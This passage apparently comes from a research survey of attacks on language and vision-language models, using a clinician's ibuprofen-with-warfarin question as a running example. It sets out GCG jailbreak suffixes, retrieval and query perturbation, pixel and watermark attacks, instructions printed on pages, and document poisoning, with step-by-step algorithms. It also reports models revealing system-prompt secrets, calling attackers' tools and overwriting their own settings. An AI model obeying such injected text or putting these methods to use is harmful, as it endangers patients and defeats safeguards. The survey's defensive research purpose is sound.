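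The difficulty is that text changes in jumps. A pixel can become slightly lighter, but there is no word a tiny step away from "warfarin". Wallace and colleagues got round this with the vectors that represent words inside the model. If L is the loss, a number that is lower the more probable the chosen answer is, then replacing a word with vector e by another with vector e′ changes the loss by roughly

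(e′ − e) · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss at the current word. This takes little computation, so the search can estimate the effect of every word in the vocabulary. It starts with a meaningless string, tests the most promising replacements on a batch of passages, keeps the best few combinations and repeats.

Wallace and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if BiDAF gave exactly the chosen answer. On new questions, the attacks succeeded for 48.3% of "who", 46.7% of "where", 44.0% of "when" and 31.6% of "why" questions. Success rates on other systems varied widely. The string for "who" questions worked 21.9% of the time on a system with a different architecture and 4.2% of the time on a version of BiDAF with different word vectors. The string for "why" questions worked 49.7% of the time on that version, more often than on the original.

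The abstract of Wallace and colleagues' paper gives a success rate of 72% for "why" questions, which matches the result for a shortened string on the second version of BiDAF. They found that string by deleting words and querying the system to see which deletions helped, so the figure doesn't measure blind transfer.

The strings worked largely because the systems relied on the type of question and little else. When Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to "who?", "when?" or "where?", the attack succeeded every time. An attacker of this kind of system therefore doesn't need to know the exact question, whereas Pintore and colleagues' attacker does.

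### Greedy coordinate gradient search

An attacker can only make a phrase-selecting system choose the wrong phrase, but a chatbot can write anything. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) adapted the search to chatbots and called it *greedy coordinate gradient* search, or GCG. To jailbreak a model, they append a string of tokens, the *suffix*, to a harmful request and search for tokens that make the model comply.

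The search needs a target, and Zou and colleagues use an affirmative opening that repeats the request, since a model that has begun to comply will usually continue. If the target consists of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, the loss is

−log P(t₁, …, tₙ | request, suffix)

Suppose the target has ten tokens. If the model gives each of them a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 23. If it gives each a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 1, and the model will probably produce the target. The search lowers the loss as follows:

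1. Start with an arbitrary suffix, 20 tokens long in the main experiments.
2. For every position in the suffix, use the gradient to estimate how each token in the vocabulary would change the loss, and keep the 256 most promising.
3. Pick 512 swaps at random from these shortlists, each changing one token, and run the model to find the true loss for each.
4. Keep the swap with the lowest loss, and return to step 2. The main experiments used 500 rounds.

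With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each round has 640,000 possible single swaps. The shortlists reduce these to 5,120, and the attack has to test only a tenth of those on the model. The tests are still necessary because the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and swapping a token is a large change.

To make a suffix that works for many requests, Zou and colleagues search for one that lowers the total loss across several requests. They add each new request once the suffix works on the earlier ones. The total can also include losses from several models.

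In white-box attacks, a suffix optimised on 25 harmful requests worked on 98% of 100 new requests to Vicuna-7B and 84% of 100 to Llama-2-7B-Chat.

The algorithm could be used for more than jailbreaks. For example, the target could be "Yes, the patient may take ibuprofen". Zou and colleagues ran a test closer to this, in which the model had to output one exact string. They succeeded for 88% of strings with Vicuna and 57% with Llama 2. But the user's message in that test contained only the attacker's tokens, so the test doesn't show how well the method works when the message also contains a note that mentions warfarin.

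The tokens usually look like gibberish, which makes them conspicuous to a person and to filters that measure how improbable a text is.

### Transfer to other models

These suffixes also worked on commercial models, which was the finding that attracted most attention. Zou and colleagues tested suffixes developed on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, with 388 harmful requests. A single suffix succeeded on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5, 29.1% of those to GPT-4 and 1.8% of those to Claude 2. When a request counted as successful if any of several suffixes worked, the rates were 86.6%, 46.9% and 2.1%. GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of the requests without any suffix, so the suffixes did not cause all of the successes on that model. Zou and colleagues suggest that transfer to the GPT models was high because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

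The results also depend on how researchers identify a successful attack. Zou and colleagues describe a success as a reasonable attempt by the model to carry out the request, which may take human judgement to identify. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) says it follows their procedure, but it counts any output as a success if it contains none of the phrases on a list that includes "I apologize" and "illegal". This rule can count nonsense as a success, and it counts a full answer as a failure if the answer includes a warning that the request is illegal.

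Later results for jailbreaks are mixed. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GCG suffixes succeeded on 17.0% of attempts against GPT-4 and 15.5% against GPT-3.5, both old models by then. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that suffixes made on Llama 3.2, the better-aligned of two open models, worked better on Qwen than suffixes made on Qwen did on Llama. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) describes 1,200 suffixes made on one small model with the same settings, some of which worked on far more requests than others. A success rate measured with two or three suffixes may therefore depend heavily on chance.

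The best evidence on newer commercial models concerns injected text. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, used GCG to plant instructions in the emails, files and other data that AgentDojo's simulated agents read. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the attacker's action, such as sending a particular email. They made the injections on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and kept ones that had worked on it at least once. They then tried them unchanged on other models:

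| Model | Injection made for one task | Injection made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The injections worked fairly well within one family of models and hardly at all outside it. All these models date from 2025, so the result may not hold for those released in 2026. The injections also aimed to make an agent act, and getting it to send the right email to the right address may well be harder than changing "no" to "yes" in an answer. Low success rates for actions therefore don't guarantee low rates for attacks on answers.

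GPT-5 was still vulnerable to automated attacks despite the poor transfer. Hofer and colleagues also tested TAP, a black-box method in which one language model writes injections in readable English and revises them based on the target's responses. With GPT-5 as both attacker and target, the injections succeeded in under 5% of runs. Over four independent attempts, however, the version of TAP designed for many tasks succeeded at least once on 30% of the task combinations. An attacker who can query the real target and try repeatedly has a much better chance than one who must rely on transfer.

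On two of the four groups of tasks, they also replaced the gradient's suggestions in GCG with random tokens. The success rate was about 33%, compared with about 25% for the original GCG. For attacks on agents, then, the gradient may contribute less than the repeated testing.

### What changes when the model has documents

These jailbreak experiments test a model on its own. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked whether the results still hold when the model is part of a system that retrieves documents. They put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, first without documents and then with five paragraphs that a keyword search of English Wikipedia had found for each question. They told the models to answer only from those paragraphs. They used Llama Guard 2, another language model, to classify each answer as safe or unsafe.

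Retrieval markedly changed the behaviour of eight of the models. Unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. The obvious explanation would be that the search had found dangerous material, but 94.7% of the retrieved sets contained no harmful answer to the question. Unsafe answers were more common even with these:

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
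| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers and found that the model sometimes put harmless information to harmful use. For example, it used a paragraph about police tracking cars by GPS to advise on avoiding pursuit. In other cases, it added dangerous information that wasn't in the paragraphs, despite the instruction to use only those. An and colleagues suspect that safety training teaches a model to refuse bare questions, and that summarising sources differs enough that the training doesn't carry over. They haven't tested this explanation directly.

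Gemma-7B appears to be an exception only because it was bad at the task. It refused 22.2% of a set of harmless questions whose answers were in the paragraphs, and a model that refuses at random will also refuse some harmful questions.

Some of the increase in unsafe answers may not matter in a real system. The categories of unsafe answer include unauthorised legal practice and tailored financial advice. An and colleagues note that answering legal questions may be acceptable if the collection consists of statutes. A hospital would have to decide which answers are unsafe.

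An and colleagues then tried jailbreaks on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, using GCG and a similar method, AutoDAN, which produces more readable suffixes. For each model, they chose 50 questions that it refused both with and without documents. On Llama-3-8B, suffixes optimised without documents had a high success rate when no documents were supplied, but most failed once retrieval was added. The gap was smaller for Mistral-7B.

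Suffixes optimised with the retrieved paragraphs in place worked better than those optimised without documents, even when the paragraphs later changed. Their success rate was high when the paragraphs stayed the same, but dropped when they changed. In a working system, the search receives the question and the suffix together, so the suffix changes which paragraphs come back. The model then reads a different text from the one the attacker prepared for.

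Testing Llama-3-8B alone would therefore have underestimated how often it gave unsafe answers to plain questions by a factor of about thirty, and overestimated the danger from ready-made suffixes. Testing the search alone wouldn't have helped either, since nearly all the retrieved paragraphs were safe. The only reliable test is of the whole system, with the instructions, search and collection it will use.

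Retrieval broke these suffixes, but that does not make it a reliable defence, because attackers could adapt. An and colleagues suggest that an attacker could penalise suffixes that change the search results, or optimise suffixes over many sets of documents at once.

### Queries that fetch the wrong passages

The suffixes optimised with documents lost some of their effect because they accidentally changed the search results. An attacker can also change the results deliberately. *Prompt Perturbation in Retrieval-Augmented Generation based Large Language Models* (2024) describes *gradient-guided prompt perturbation*, a method that adds a short prefix to a question so that the search misses the right passage.

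This attack adds a prefix to the question in systems that search by meaning. An encoder M turns each passage and each question into a vector, and the search returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. Adding a prefix a to a question u changes the search vector from M(u) to M(a + u), where a + u is the prefix followed by the question. The attacker uses gradients to choose a prefix that moves this vector towards a target, so that a wrong passage enters the top results and the right one drops out.

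Suppose, with invented numbers, that the search returns the three passages most similar to the clinician's question. The warning about ibuprofen and warfarin has a similarity of 0.84 and the third-closest passage has 0.80, so the search returns the warning. If a prefix lowers the warning's similarity to 0.71 and raises those of three passages on sports injuries to 0.78, the model doesn't receive the warning. Its answer may then be correct according to the passages it received but wrong for the patient.

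The attacker hasn't altered any document, so checking the collection for tampering wouldn't reveal the attack. The prefix contains no instruction to the model and needn't resemble a harmful request. But the attacker needs gradients from the encoder to find the prefix, and someone has to get it into the clinician's query.

*AIP* (Adversarial Instructional Prompt, 2025) suggests a way to get hostile text into honest people's queries. Many users copy a ready-made instruction, perhaps from a colleague or a website, that tells the model how to answer, and then add their question to it. AIP hides the attack in that reusable instruction and does not change the question.

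The attacker first drafts an instruction and documents to plant in the collection, then generates varied questions that users might ask, and finally optimises the instruction and documents together over those questions. The instruction has to read naturally, remain useful for ordinary purposes and work for different questions. This is a black-box attack, unlike gradient-guided perturbation.

AIP needs the attacker's documents to be in the collection, so it is a form of corpus poisoning as well as an attack through the query. The paper acknowledges that adding them may be impossible where an organisation controls its collection tightly. A hospital that lets staff share instructions but strictly limits who can add guidelines would therefore be much less exposed than one that searches the open web. AIP also assumes that the instruction and the search process stay fixed, whereas many real systems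 rewrite instructions or re-rank documents.

### Malicious users and misled users

Studies of crafted queries often use similar algorithms for two different situations. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants the harmful answer. In the other situation, someone else has tampered with a prefix or instruction while the user is honest and wants the right answer, and the person harmed may be the user or, in a hospital, the patient. Simulations with tampered patient queries are of the second kind.

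Refusal is a good outcome when a malicious user asks how to poison someone. The developer can train the model to refuse, check its answers for dangerous content and suspend accounts that keep trying. These measures do little for the misled clinician, who is the victim of the attack. Asking about ibuprofen is legitimate, so there is no reason to suspend the clinician's account, and a filter for dangerous content would not flag the answer "yes, the patient may take it".

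Several measures could protect an honest user's question from tampering. The software can show the clinician the complete query before sending it, including any text that came from a template or the clipboard. It can search using only the clinician's own words, which would stop a prefix in the shared instruction from affecting which evidence is retrieved. The hospital can also review shared instructions before staff use them, as it would review software. For important questions, the system could answer once with the shared instruction and once without, and alert the clinician if the answers differ.

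These precautions rely on the user's cooperation, so they are useless against a malicious user, who would approve the tampered query. They also work only if the software can identify which words the clinician typed. If the clinician pastes a paragraph from a website into the question box, only the clinician can tell the attacker's words from their own.

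## Experiments that alter the page image

Gradient-based search is easier on a page image than on text, because pixels, unlike tokens, can change by tiny amounts.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard method is *projected gradient descent*. Suppose an attacker has a scan of the discharge note, x, and knows that the system will ask whether the patient may take ibuprofen, q. The attacker wants the answer y*, "yes", and looks for pixel changes δ that make this loss small:

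L = −log P(y* | x + δ, q)

No pixel may change by more than a limit, ε. The search works as follows:

1. Start with the unaltered page, or add a little random noise.
2. Use the gradient of the loss to find out, for every pixel, whether making it lighter or darker would make "yes" more probable.
3. Move every pixel a small step in that direction.
4. Cut back any change larger than ε, and any brightness outside the range from 0 (black) to 255 (white). This is the "projection".
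5. Return to step 2.

With a limit of 8, a light grey pixel of brightness 200 stays between 192 and 208. A person would hardly notice a change this small, but a scanned page has millions of pixels, and the attack moves nearly all of them in a direction that helps the attacker. For an untargeted attack, the attacker instead raises the model's loss on the correct answer.

The attacker can also confine the changes to a *patch*, such as a stamp or a logo, by setting the limit to zero everywhere else. The limit inside the patch can then be much higher, because a strange-looking stamp attracts less attention than a strange-looking page.

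Gradient attacks on documents began with text recognition. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, trace them to a 2018 attack by Song and Shmatikov on images of printed text and a 2020 attack that hid its changes in a watermark. Fronteau, Paran and Shabou (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification*, attacked networks that sort pages into 16 types, such as emails and news articles. Without an attack, EfficientNet classified 90.8% of 1,000 test pages correctly and ResNet 89.0%. One gradient step, with changes limited to 2% of the brightness range, cut accuracy to 18.3% and 25.3% respectively, and twenty steps with the same limit cut it to 0% and 0.3%.

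### Choosing the answer to a known question

A classifier has only a few possible outputs, and Fronteau and colleagues counted any wrong one as a success. Pintore and colleagues attempted the harder task of making a model output an exact phrase they had chosen. They used 1,000 invoice pages with five questions each, and target phrases such as "Unclear" and "Retry". They had full access to Pix2Struct and Donut and knew the questions in advance.

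Both models resize the page first, so Pintore and colleagues rewrote the resizing code to let gradients pass back to the original pixels. They used this version only to make the attack, then saved the altered pages as ordinary image files and tested them on the unmodified public models.

The usual loss was enough for Pix2Struct, but it stopped improving on Donut before the model gave the chosen answer. For Donut they therefore wrote a loss that looks at each token of the chosen answer separately:

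loss for token t = (highest score of any token) − (score of the chosen token)

The loss for a token is zero if the chosen token already has the highest score, and the total loss is the average over the tokens. Suppose the chosen answer is "Try later" and each word is one token. If "Try" already has the highest score, its loss is 0. If "later" scores 7 and the leading token scores 12, the loss for "later" is 5 and the average is 2.5. Only the loss for "later" is left to reduce, whereas the usual loss would also keep pushing up the probability of "Try". Once the total reaches zero, the model outputs exactly the chosen answer, because it picks the highest-scoring token at each step.

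When the attack targeted one question and could change any part of the page, it succeeded on nearly 100% of pages with Pix2Struct and just under 80% with Donut. The changes were limited to 8 brightness levels for Pix2Struct and 32 for Donut. Pintore and colleagues call the full-page changes imperceptible, but they report no test with human readers.

They also tried a square patch in the bottom right corner, with sides 15% as long as the page's shorter side and a limit of 96. The patch still worked on almost every page with Pix2Struct, but on fewer than 20% of pages with Donut.

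Controlling several answers on the same page was harder. An attack on several questions counted as a success only if every answer matched the phrase the attacker had chosen for it. The success rate fell gradually for Pix2Struct as the number of questions rose, but for Donut it was already close to zero at two questions.

The "Denial of Answer" attack took a single gradient step away from the correct answers. Its success rate was high when it targeted one question and lower when it targeted several, because success then required wrong answers to all of them. These rates overstate the attack's effect, since both models often answered incorrectly before the attack.

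Pintore and colleagues found that an attack averaged over several questions, whether targeted or untargeted, had little effect on the answers to other questions about the page, though they had expected it might spoil those too. An attacker using this method therefore has to predict the question.

### A watermark that works for any question

*When Watermarks Turn Adversarial* (Han, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes WASP, an attack that does not require the attacker to know the question. The attacker prints a watermark across the page, in most tests the word "confidential" repeated diagonally in pale letters, and alters only the pixels inside the letters, which cover about 8% of the page. Watermarks hide the changes well because many real documents have them, so software cannot simply reject every watermarked page.

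WASP attacks the vectors that the image encoder passes to the language model, known as *visual tokens*. For each token i, it compares the vector from the clean page, cᵢ, with the vector from the altered page, aᵢ:

ℓᵢ = max(0, cos(cᵢ, aᵢ))

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Lowering ℓᵢ makes the language model receive something that no longer resembles that part of the page. The formula does not include the question or the answer.

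Averaging ℓᵢ over the whole page could leave one small region intact, and that region might contain the word "warfarin". Han and colleagues therefore divide the tokens into R groups, take the average sᵣ in each, and combine the averages as

(1/β) × log[(1/R) × Σ exp(β sᵣ)]

With β = 10, the combined loss is close to the largest of the group averages. If nine of ten equally large groups have a loss of 0.1 and the tenth has a loss of 0.9, the ordinary average is 0.18, which makes the attack look nearly complete. The combined loss is 0.67, so the search concentrates on the tenth group. This change raised the success rate from 87.60% to 96.81% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 69.69% to 71.93% on InternVL2.5.

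Both models are open vision-language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Han and colleagues tested them on the DocVQA validation set, which has 1,285 pages and 5,349 questions. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly on the clean page, and an attack succeeded if the model then gave a wrong answer, an irrelevant one or none at all. Another language model judged the answers.

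| Page | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary watermark | 4.01% | 8.90% |
| Watermark with random changes of similar size | 5.21% | 8.29% |
| WASP | 96.81% | 71.93% |

The random changes did no more damage than the watermark alone, or hardly any more, so it is the optimisation that makes WASP effective.

Fifteen volunteers judged whether they could read all the original text on a page. They said yes for 97.9% of the pages altered for Qwen and 97.6% of those altered for InternVL, compared with 98.4% for ordinary watermarks and 99.2% for clean pages. They did not have to copy out the text, so a misread digit would not have shown up in these figures.

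The watermark does not need to cover the words to work. When Han and colleagues moved it into the margins and other empty areas, so that only 1.36% of its strokes lay in blocks of text, it still succeeded 99.05% of the time on Qwen. On InternVL, it succeeded 21.62% of the time in those areas and 64.13% near text. They suggest the models differ because distant parts of the page can influence one another in Qwen, while InternVL processes the page as separate tiles plus a thumbnail, but they have not tested this explanation.

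### Why one attack needs the question and the other does not

The two attacks interfere at different stages. In Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5, the encoder turns the page into visual tokens before the model uses the question. If those tokens no longer resemble the page, answers to every question about it get worse. Pintore and colleagues instead push the model towards a particular answer to a particular question, and the small change needed can leave the rest of the page's content unaffected. In Pix2Struct, the question is part of the image, so a new question changes the encoder's input.

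This cannot be the whole explanation, because Donut's encoder doesn't receive the question either. The Denial of Answer attack also took only one gradient step, while WASP took 250 and could change the brightness of a stroke by up to half the full range. Neither paper tests both methods on the same model. With more steps, the denial attack on Donut might well have worked on new questions too, so the result from Pintore and colleagues is only weak evidence that such attacks depend on knowing the question.

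WASP's attacker gives up control of the answer in exchange for this freedom. In one example, Qwen answered "100,000,000 pounds" where the page said 26,761. An accountant would probably notice this error, but it counts as a success, as a plausible wrong figure would.

Both attacks need white-box access, although WASP needs it only for the image part of the model. The attacker also has to make each page separately, which took an average of about 17 minutes per DocVQA page with Qwen and 8 minutes with InternVL.

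### Transfer between models

Han and colleagues also took pages made for one model and gave them to others, using 200 pages with 894 questions:

| Made for | Tested on | Ordinary watermark | WASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5, 8B | InternVL2.5, 2B | 12.06% | 50.07% |
| LLaVA with Mistral | LLaVA with Vicuna | 24.17% | 66.28% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | Qwen2.5-VL, 3B | 6.06% | 17.09% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | InternVL2.5, 8B | 9.46% | 12.29% |
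| InternVL2.5, 8B | Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 5.20% | 11.35% |

The attack transfers fairly well between some models whose image encoders have the same design, and poorly otherwise. Hofer and colleagues found a similar pattern for injected text. An attacker can therefore practise on a related model, which makes a hospital that runs a small open model, or a product built on one, easier to attack than the term "white-box" suggests.

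### Errors that begin with the layout

Many systems first use a *parser* to convert the page image to structured text, which another model then reads or a search component indexes. MinerU2.5, an open parser, first processes the whole page to locate headings, paragraphs and tables, then crops out each block and reads it.

WASP severely degraded this parser's output. Han and colleagues measured the edit distance between that output and the true text, where 0 is a perfect copy and 1 means essentially nothing matches. Over 1,651 pages, the distance was 0.064 with an ordinary watermark and 0.839 with WASP.

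To find out which stage had failed, they mixed the stages on 200 pages. They combined the layout from one version of the page with the image content from the other:

| Layout taken from | Content taken from | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Altered page | Altered page | 0.847 |
| Clean page | Altered page | 0.072 |
| Altered page | Clean page | 0.843 |

The parser read the altered pixels almost perfectly when given the correct layout, but failed even on clean pixels when given the wrong one. On 37 of the 200 pages it found no blocks at all. However, the attack targeted the layout stage, so this test does not show that the reading stage would withstand an attack aimed at it.

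Layout errors can arise without optimisation. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Document Parsers Break?*, put simple marks on 1,000 pages and found that the area covered was a poor guide to the harm. A thin line in the wrong place could make the parser skip a line of text and join the sentences on either side. In one comparison, marks that disrupted the page's structure covered about 0.1% of the page and lowered the share of exactly right answers from 63.5% to 56.2% with another version of MinerU. Erasing the same area lowered it only to 63.1%. The structural marks also reduced a keyword search's success within its top five results from 94.6% to 81.0%.

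A missing line is particularly dangerous in a medication list. If the parser drops "warfarin 5 mg daily", the output is a tidy list of the patient's other drugs, with no sign to the model or the clinician that one is missing.

### Pixel noise without access to the model

An attacker who cannot see inside the model has no gradient, but can estimate one. Sun and colleagues try this on DeepSeek-OCR, a model that transcribes page images, using only the text it returns. They add a random pattern of noise u to the page, subtract the same pattern from another copy, and compare how the two outputs score:

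estimated gradient = average of [L(x + hu) − L(x − hu)] / 2h × u

Here h sets the strength of the noise, and L measures how close the transcription is to the one the attacker wants. Each pattern requires two queries, however many pixels the page has.

Black-box noise has worked poorly as an attack so far. On some demonstration pages the model repeated itself, stopped early or output part of its own instructions. But attempts to make it output chosen text failed, and none of the nine pages completed in the formal pilot met the criterion for success, which required similarity to the original transcription to fall to 5% or less. A harmful error such as one wrong dose would not come close to meeting that criterion, so Sun and colleagues have not shown that black-box noise is harmless.

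A black-box attacker does better if the model returns probabilities as well as an answer. Fronteau and colleagues used these probabilities to reduce EfficientNet's accuracy to 2.5% and ResNet's to 39.7%, although the attack took 40 times as long as the gradient version.

### Instructions written on the page

Vision-language models can read, so an attacker can add an instruction to the page in ordinary type, which is often simpler than perturbing its pixels. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Repeat-After-Me*, found that this often failed when the user had asked a clear question. The models seemed to treat the text as part of the document. A line describing what the attacker wanted done made the three commercial models tested call the attacker's tool in at most 18% of cases.

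Their own attack adds one line at the top of the page that asks the model to begin its reply with words that the line supplies. The model will usually continue from those words, as it does with the affirmative openings that GCG aims for. The attack doesn't try to replace the user's question, and the model can even answer it afterwards.

The attack then improves the wording by trial and error. One language model writes 32 variants of the line, the software prints each on the page and sends the page to the target, and a second model scores the replies from 1 to 10. The best variant is the starting point for the next round, for up to 50 rounds, or 1,600 queries. Wordings that worked go into a library for later attacks.

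Chen and colleagues used 100 pages from DocVQA, each with an ordinary question about its content. In one test, the attacker wanted a piece of private information from the system prompt, which told the model not to reveal it. In the other, the attacker needed the model to call a particular tool with exactly the right arguments.

| Model | Revealed private information | Called the attacker's tool |
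|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 85% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 100% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 82% | 85% |

The search was essential against the most resistant models. The basic line made Claude Opus 4.7 call the tool in only 4% of cases, and successful attacks on the model took a median of 17 rounds.

Some attacks also worked without access to the target model. Lines developed on Claude Opus 4.7 made GPT-5.5 call the tool in 20% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 39%. Lines moved to a different page with a different question succeeded in 30% and 56% of cases on the model they were developed for. Pixel changes were much less successful. Chen and colleagues optimised unlimited changes on three open models at once and had no success on any of the six targets. WASP transferred better between related models, but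 it only had to produce a wrong answer, not a specific one.

Adding an image can also make an attack work when it usually fails as text alone. Chen and colleagues simulated OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, in a public chat channel where its instructions warned against commands from strangers. When the attack used only text, the assistant overwrote its own settings in 0% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 32% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding an image raised the rates to 90% and 100%.

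None of these tests measures whether the added line can turn "no" into "yes", which matters most for the ibuprofen question. The method suits that goal because the attacker only has to supply the first word. But the scan also contains the word "warfarin", and the model may be less likely to contradict the page than to add something to its answer.

A person looking at the page could read the line at the top. Chen and colleagues tested fainter versions, reducing the contrast until the line nearly matched the page. The success rate fell from 47% to zero against Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but only from 85% to 77% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Small type had a similar effect: at a height of 8 pixels, the line worked in 7% of cases on Claude Opus 4.7, 5% on GPT-5.5 and 76% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Whether text hidden in a medical scan or a manuscript will work therefore depends heavily on the model. The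 faint versions used wording developed for readable text, so wording developed for faint text might work better.

### Defences that change or check the image

The easiest defence is to process the page before the model reads it, in the hope of destroying the attacker's changes. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, gave erratic results when Fronteau and colleagues tested it on document classifiers. Against one 20-step attack it raised EfficientNet's accuracy from 0% to 78.8%, but against a close variant only to 6.7%. ResNet's accuracy stayed below 6% against both. Compression also lowered accuracy on unattacked pages by 3 to 4 percentage points and made both networks more vulnerable to attacks transferred from another network. Converting pages to grey was just as unreliable.

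Rescaling is more effective against WASP, at least on one model. When Han and colleagues limited the longer side of the page to 1,280 pixels, the attack's success rate fell from 97.62% to 16.58% on Qwen, not far above the 9.09% for an ordinary watermark, but only from 72.02% to 48.89% on InternVL. Optimising the attack for several page sizes at once raised the rates at that size to 32.89% on Qwen and 63.89% on InternVL, but weakened the attack on full-size pages.

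Chen and colleagues tested several defences on pages carrying their added line. One halves the resolution and then restores it, which also smooths the image. Others use a separate model to read the text on the page and give this text to the main model along with the image. The figures show how often the attacker's tool call succeeded:

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
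| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving and restoring the resolution | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Separate reader that omits injections | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, with a warning about text found only in the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Separate reader that keeps all text, with warnings around it | 21% | 6% | 5% |

No defence worked well on all three models. The attackers developed every line against undefended models, so these are fixed attacks. An attack that took the defence into account would probably succeed more often. Blurring is also a problem for a hospital because it may remove small print and decimal points along with the attack.

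None of these separate readers checked the answer independently. A stricter design would transcribe the page with different software, answer the question from that text alone, and alert the clinician if the two answers disagreed. This ought to catch noise made for one model, since WASP rarely transfers between models of unrelated design. It would be less effective against a readable instruction, because both systems would read it, and it would not help against the false sentence about warfarin. The attacks on text recognition show that the second reader can also be a target.

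The best results come from *adversarial training*, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it the right output for the altered pages. After this training, Fronteau and colleagues' EfficientNet was 87.7% accurate under the 20-step attacks that had reduced its accuracy to zero, and ResNet was about 84% accurate. Accuracy on unaltered pages fell by less than 2 percentage points.

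These figures come from small images (240 pixels square) and from attacks much like those used in training. The task also left more room for error, because a classifier can recognise a letter by its general appearance even if it gets many words wrong, whereas the answer about ibuprofen may depend on a single word. For models that answer questions about pages, Pintore and colleagues propose adversarial training, more robust preprocessing and detectors for unusual inputs, but test none of these defences.

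## Experiments that poison the collection a model searches

The attacks on page images assume that the model reads the altered page, but an attacker who plants a document in a large archive cannot be sure that the model will read it.

### Two conditions for a planted document

A planted document changes an answer only if the search returns it for the user's query and the model then gives the answer the attacker wants. The chance of success is therefore a product:

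P(success) = P(the search returns the document) × P(the model gives the attacker's answer, once it has the document)

Suppose someone plants a forged guideline that permits ibuprofen with warfarin, and clinicians ask 200 times whether a patient can take the two drugs together. If the search returns the forgery for 40% of these questions, the model reads it 80 times. If the model answers "yes" half of those times, it gives 40 dangerous answers, and the attack's success rate is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. An experiment that handed the forgery directly to the model would report 50%.

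The second factor depends on the other retrieved texts as well as the forgery itself. A forgery retrieved with four genuine warnings has to outweigh them, which isn't necessary if all five texts are forged. The model also receives any words the attacker added to get the forgery retrieved, and these may help or hinder the deception.

### PoisonedRAG

Later studies mostly compare their results with PoisonedRAG, an attack that Wei Zou and colleagues (a different team from the one that developed GCG) introduced in 2024. *GRADA* (Zheng, Gema and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack's poisoned texts as two passages joined together, one for each condition. The first gets the text retrieved. In the black-box version, it is a copy of the target question, which brings the text's vector close to the question's. In the white-box version, the attacker uses access to the retriever to optimise the wording.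 The second passage leads the model to the attacker's answer.

The original experiment planted five texts for each question in a system that retrieved five. According to Zheng and colleagues, the search then returned only poisoned texts and the attack always succeeded. That setup is a poor test of how a model weighs conflicting evidence, so they repeated the attack with one planted text. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, it succeeded on 55.7% of questions from Natural Questions (Google searches) and 46.5% of those from MS MARCO (Bing searches).

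A large collection gives little protection. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran the PoisonedRAG attack on collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. They planted ten texts for each of 100 questions, so poisoned texts made up less than 0.04% of each collection. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one document, the attack succeeded 66.1% of the time with Llama-3.1-8B, even though the system reworded each question before searching.

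PoisonedRAG's attacker has to know the question and copies it into the planted text, which makes the text easy to spot. Later attacks each try to remove one of these weaknesses.

### Ordinary questions over large collections

Chang, Bao and colleagues tested how often a search returns planted text in response to ordinary questions (*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, USENIX Security 2026). They used 11 standard collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, on subjects including medicine and finance. For each of 100 questions per collection, they planted one text, an instruction to answer "Yes" to everything. Without further preparation, this text never reached the top five results in any collection.

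They then put a short *trigger*, usually of ten tokens, in front of the instruction. Its only purpose is to bring the vector of the whole text closer to the question's. Their attacker cannot see inside the embedding model that produces these vectors, but can pay to use it. The attacker looks for a good trigger with an established technique called the cross-entropy method:

1. Give every token in the vocabulary the same probability at each of the ten positions.
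2. Draw 5,000 triggers at random from these probabilities.
3. Put each trigger in front of the instruction and measure how similar the result is to the question.
4. Keep the best fifth, and count how often each token occurs at each position.
5. Shift the probabilities towards these counts and return to step 2, for 30 rounds.

The shift follows this rule:

new probability = 0.45 × old probability + 0.55 × share among the best triggers

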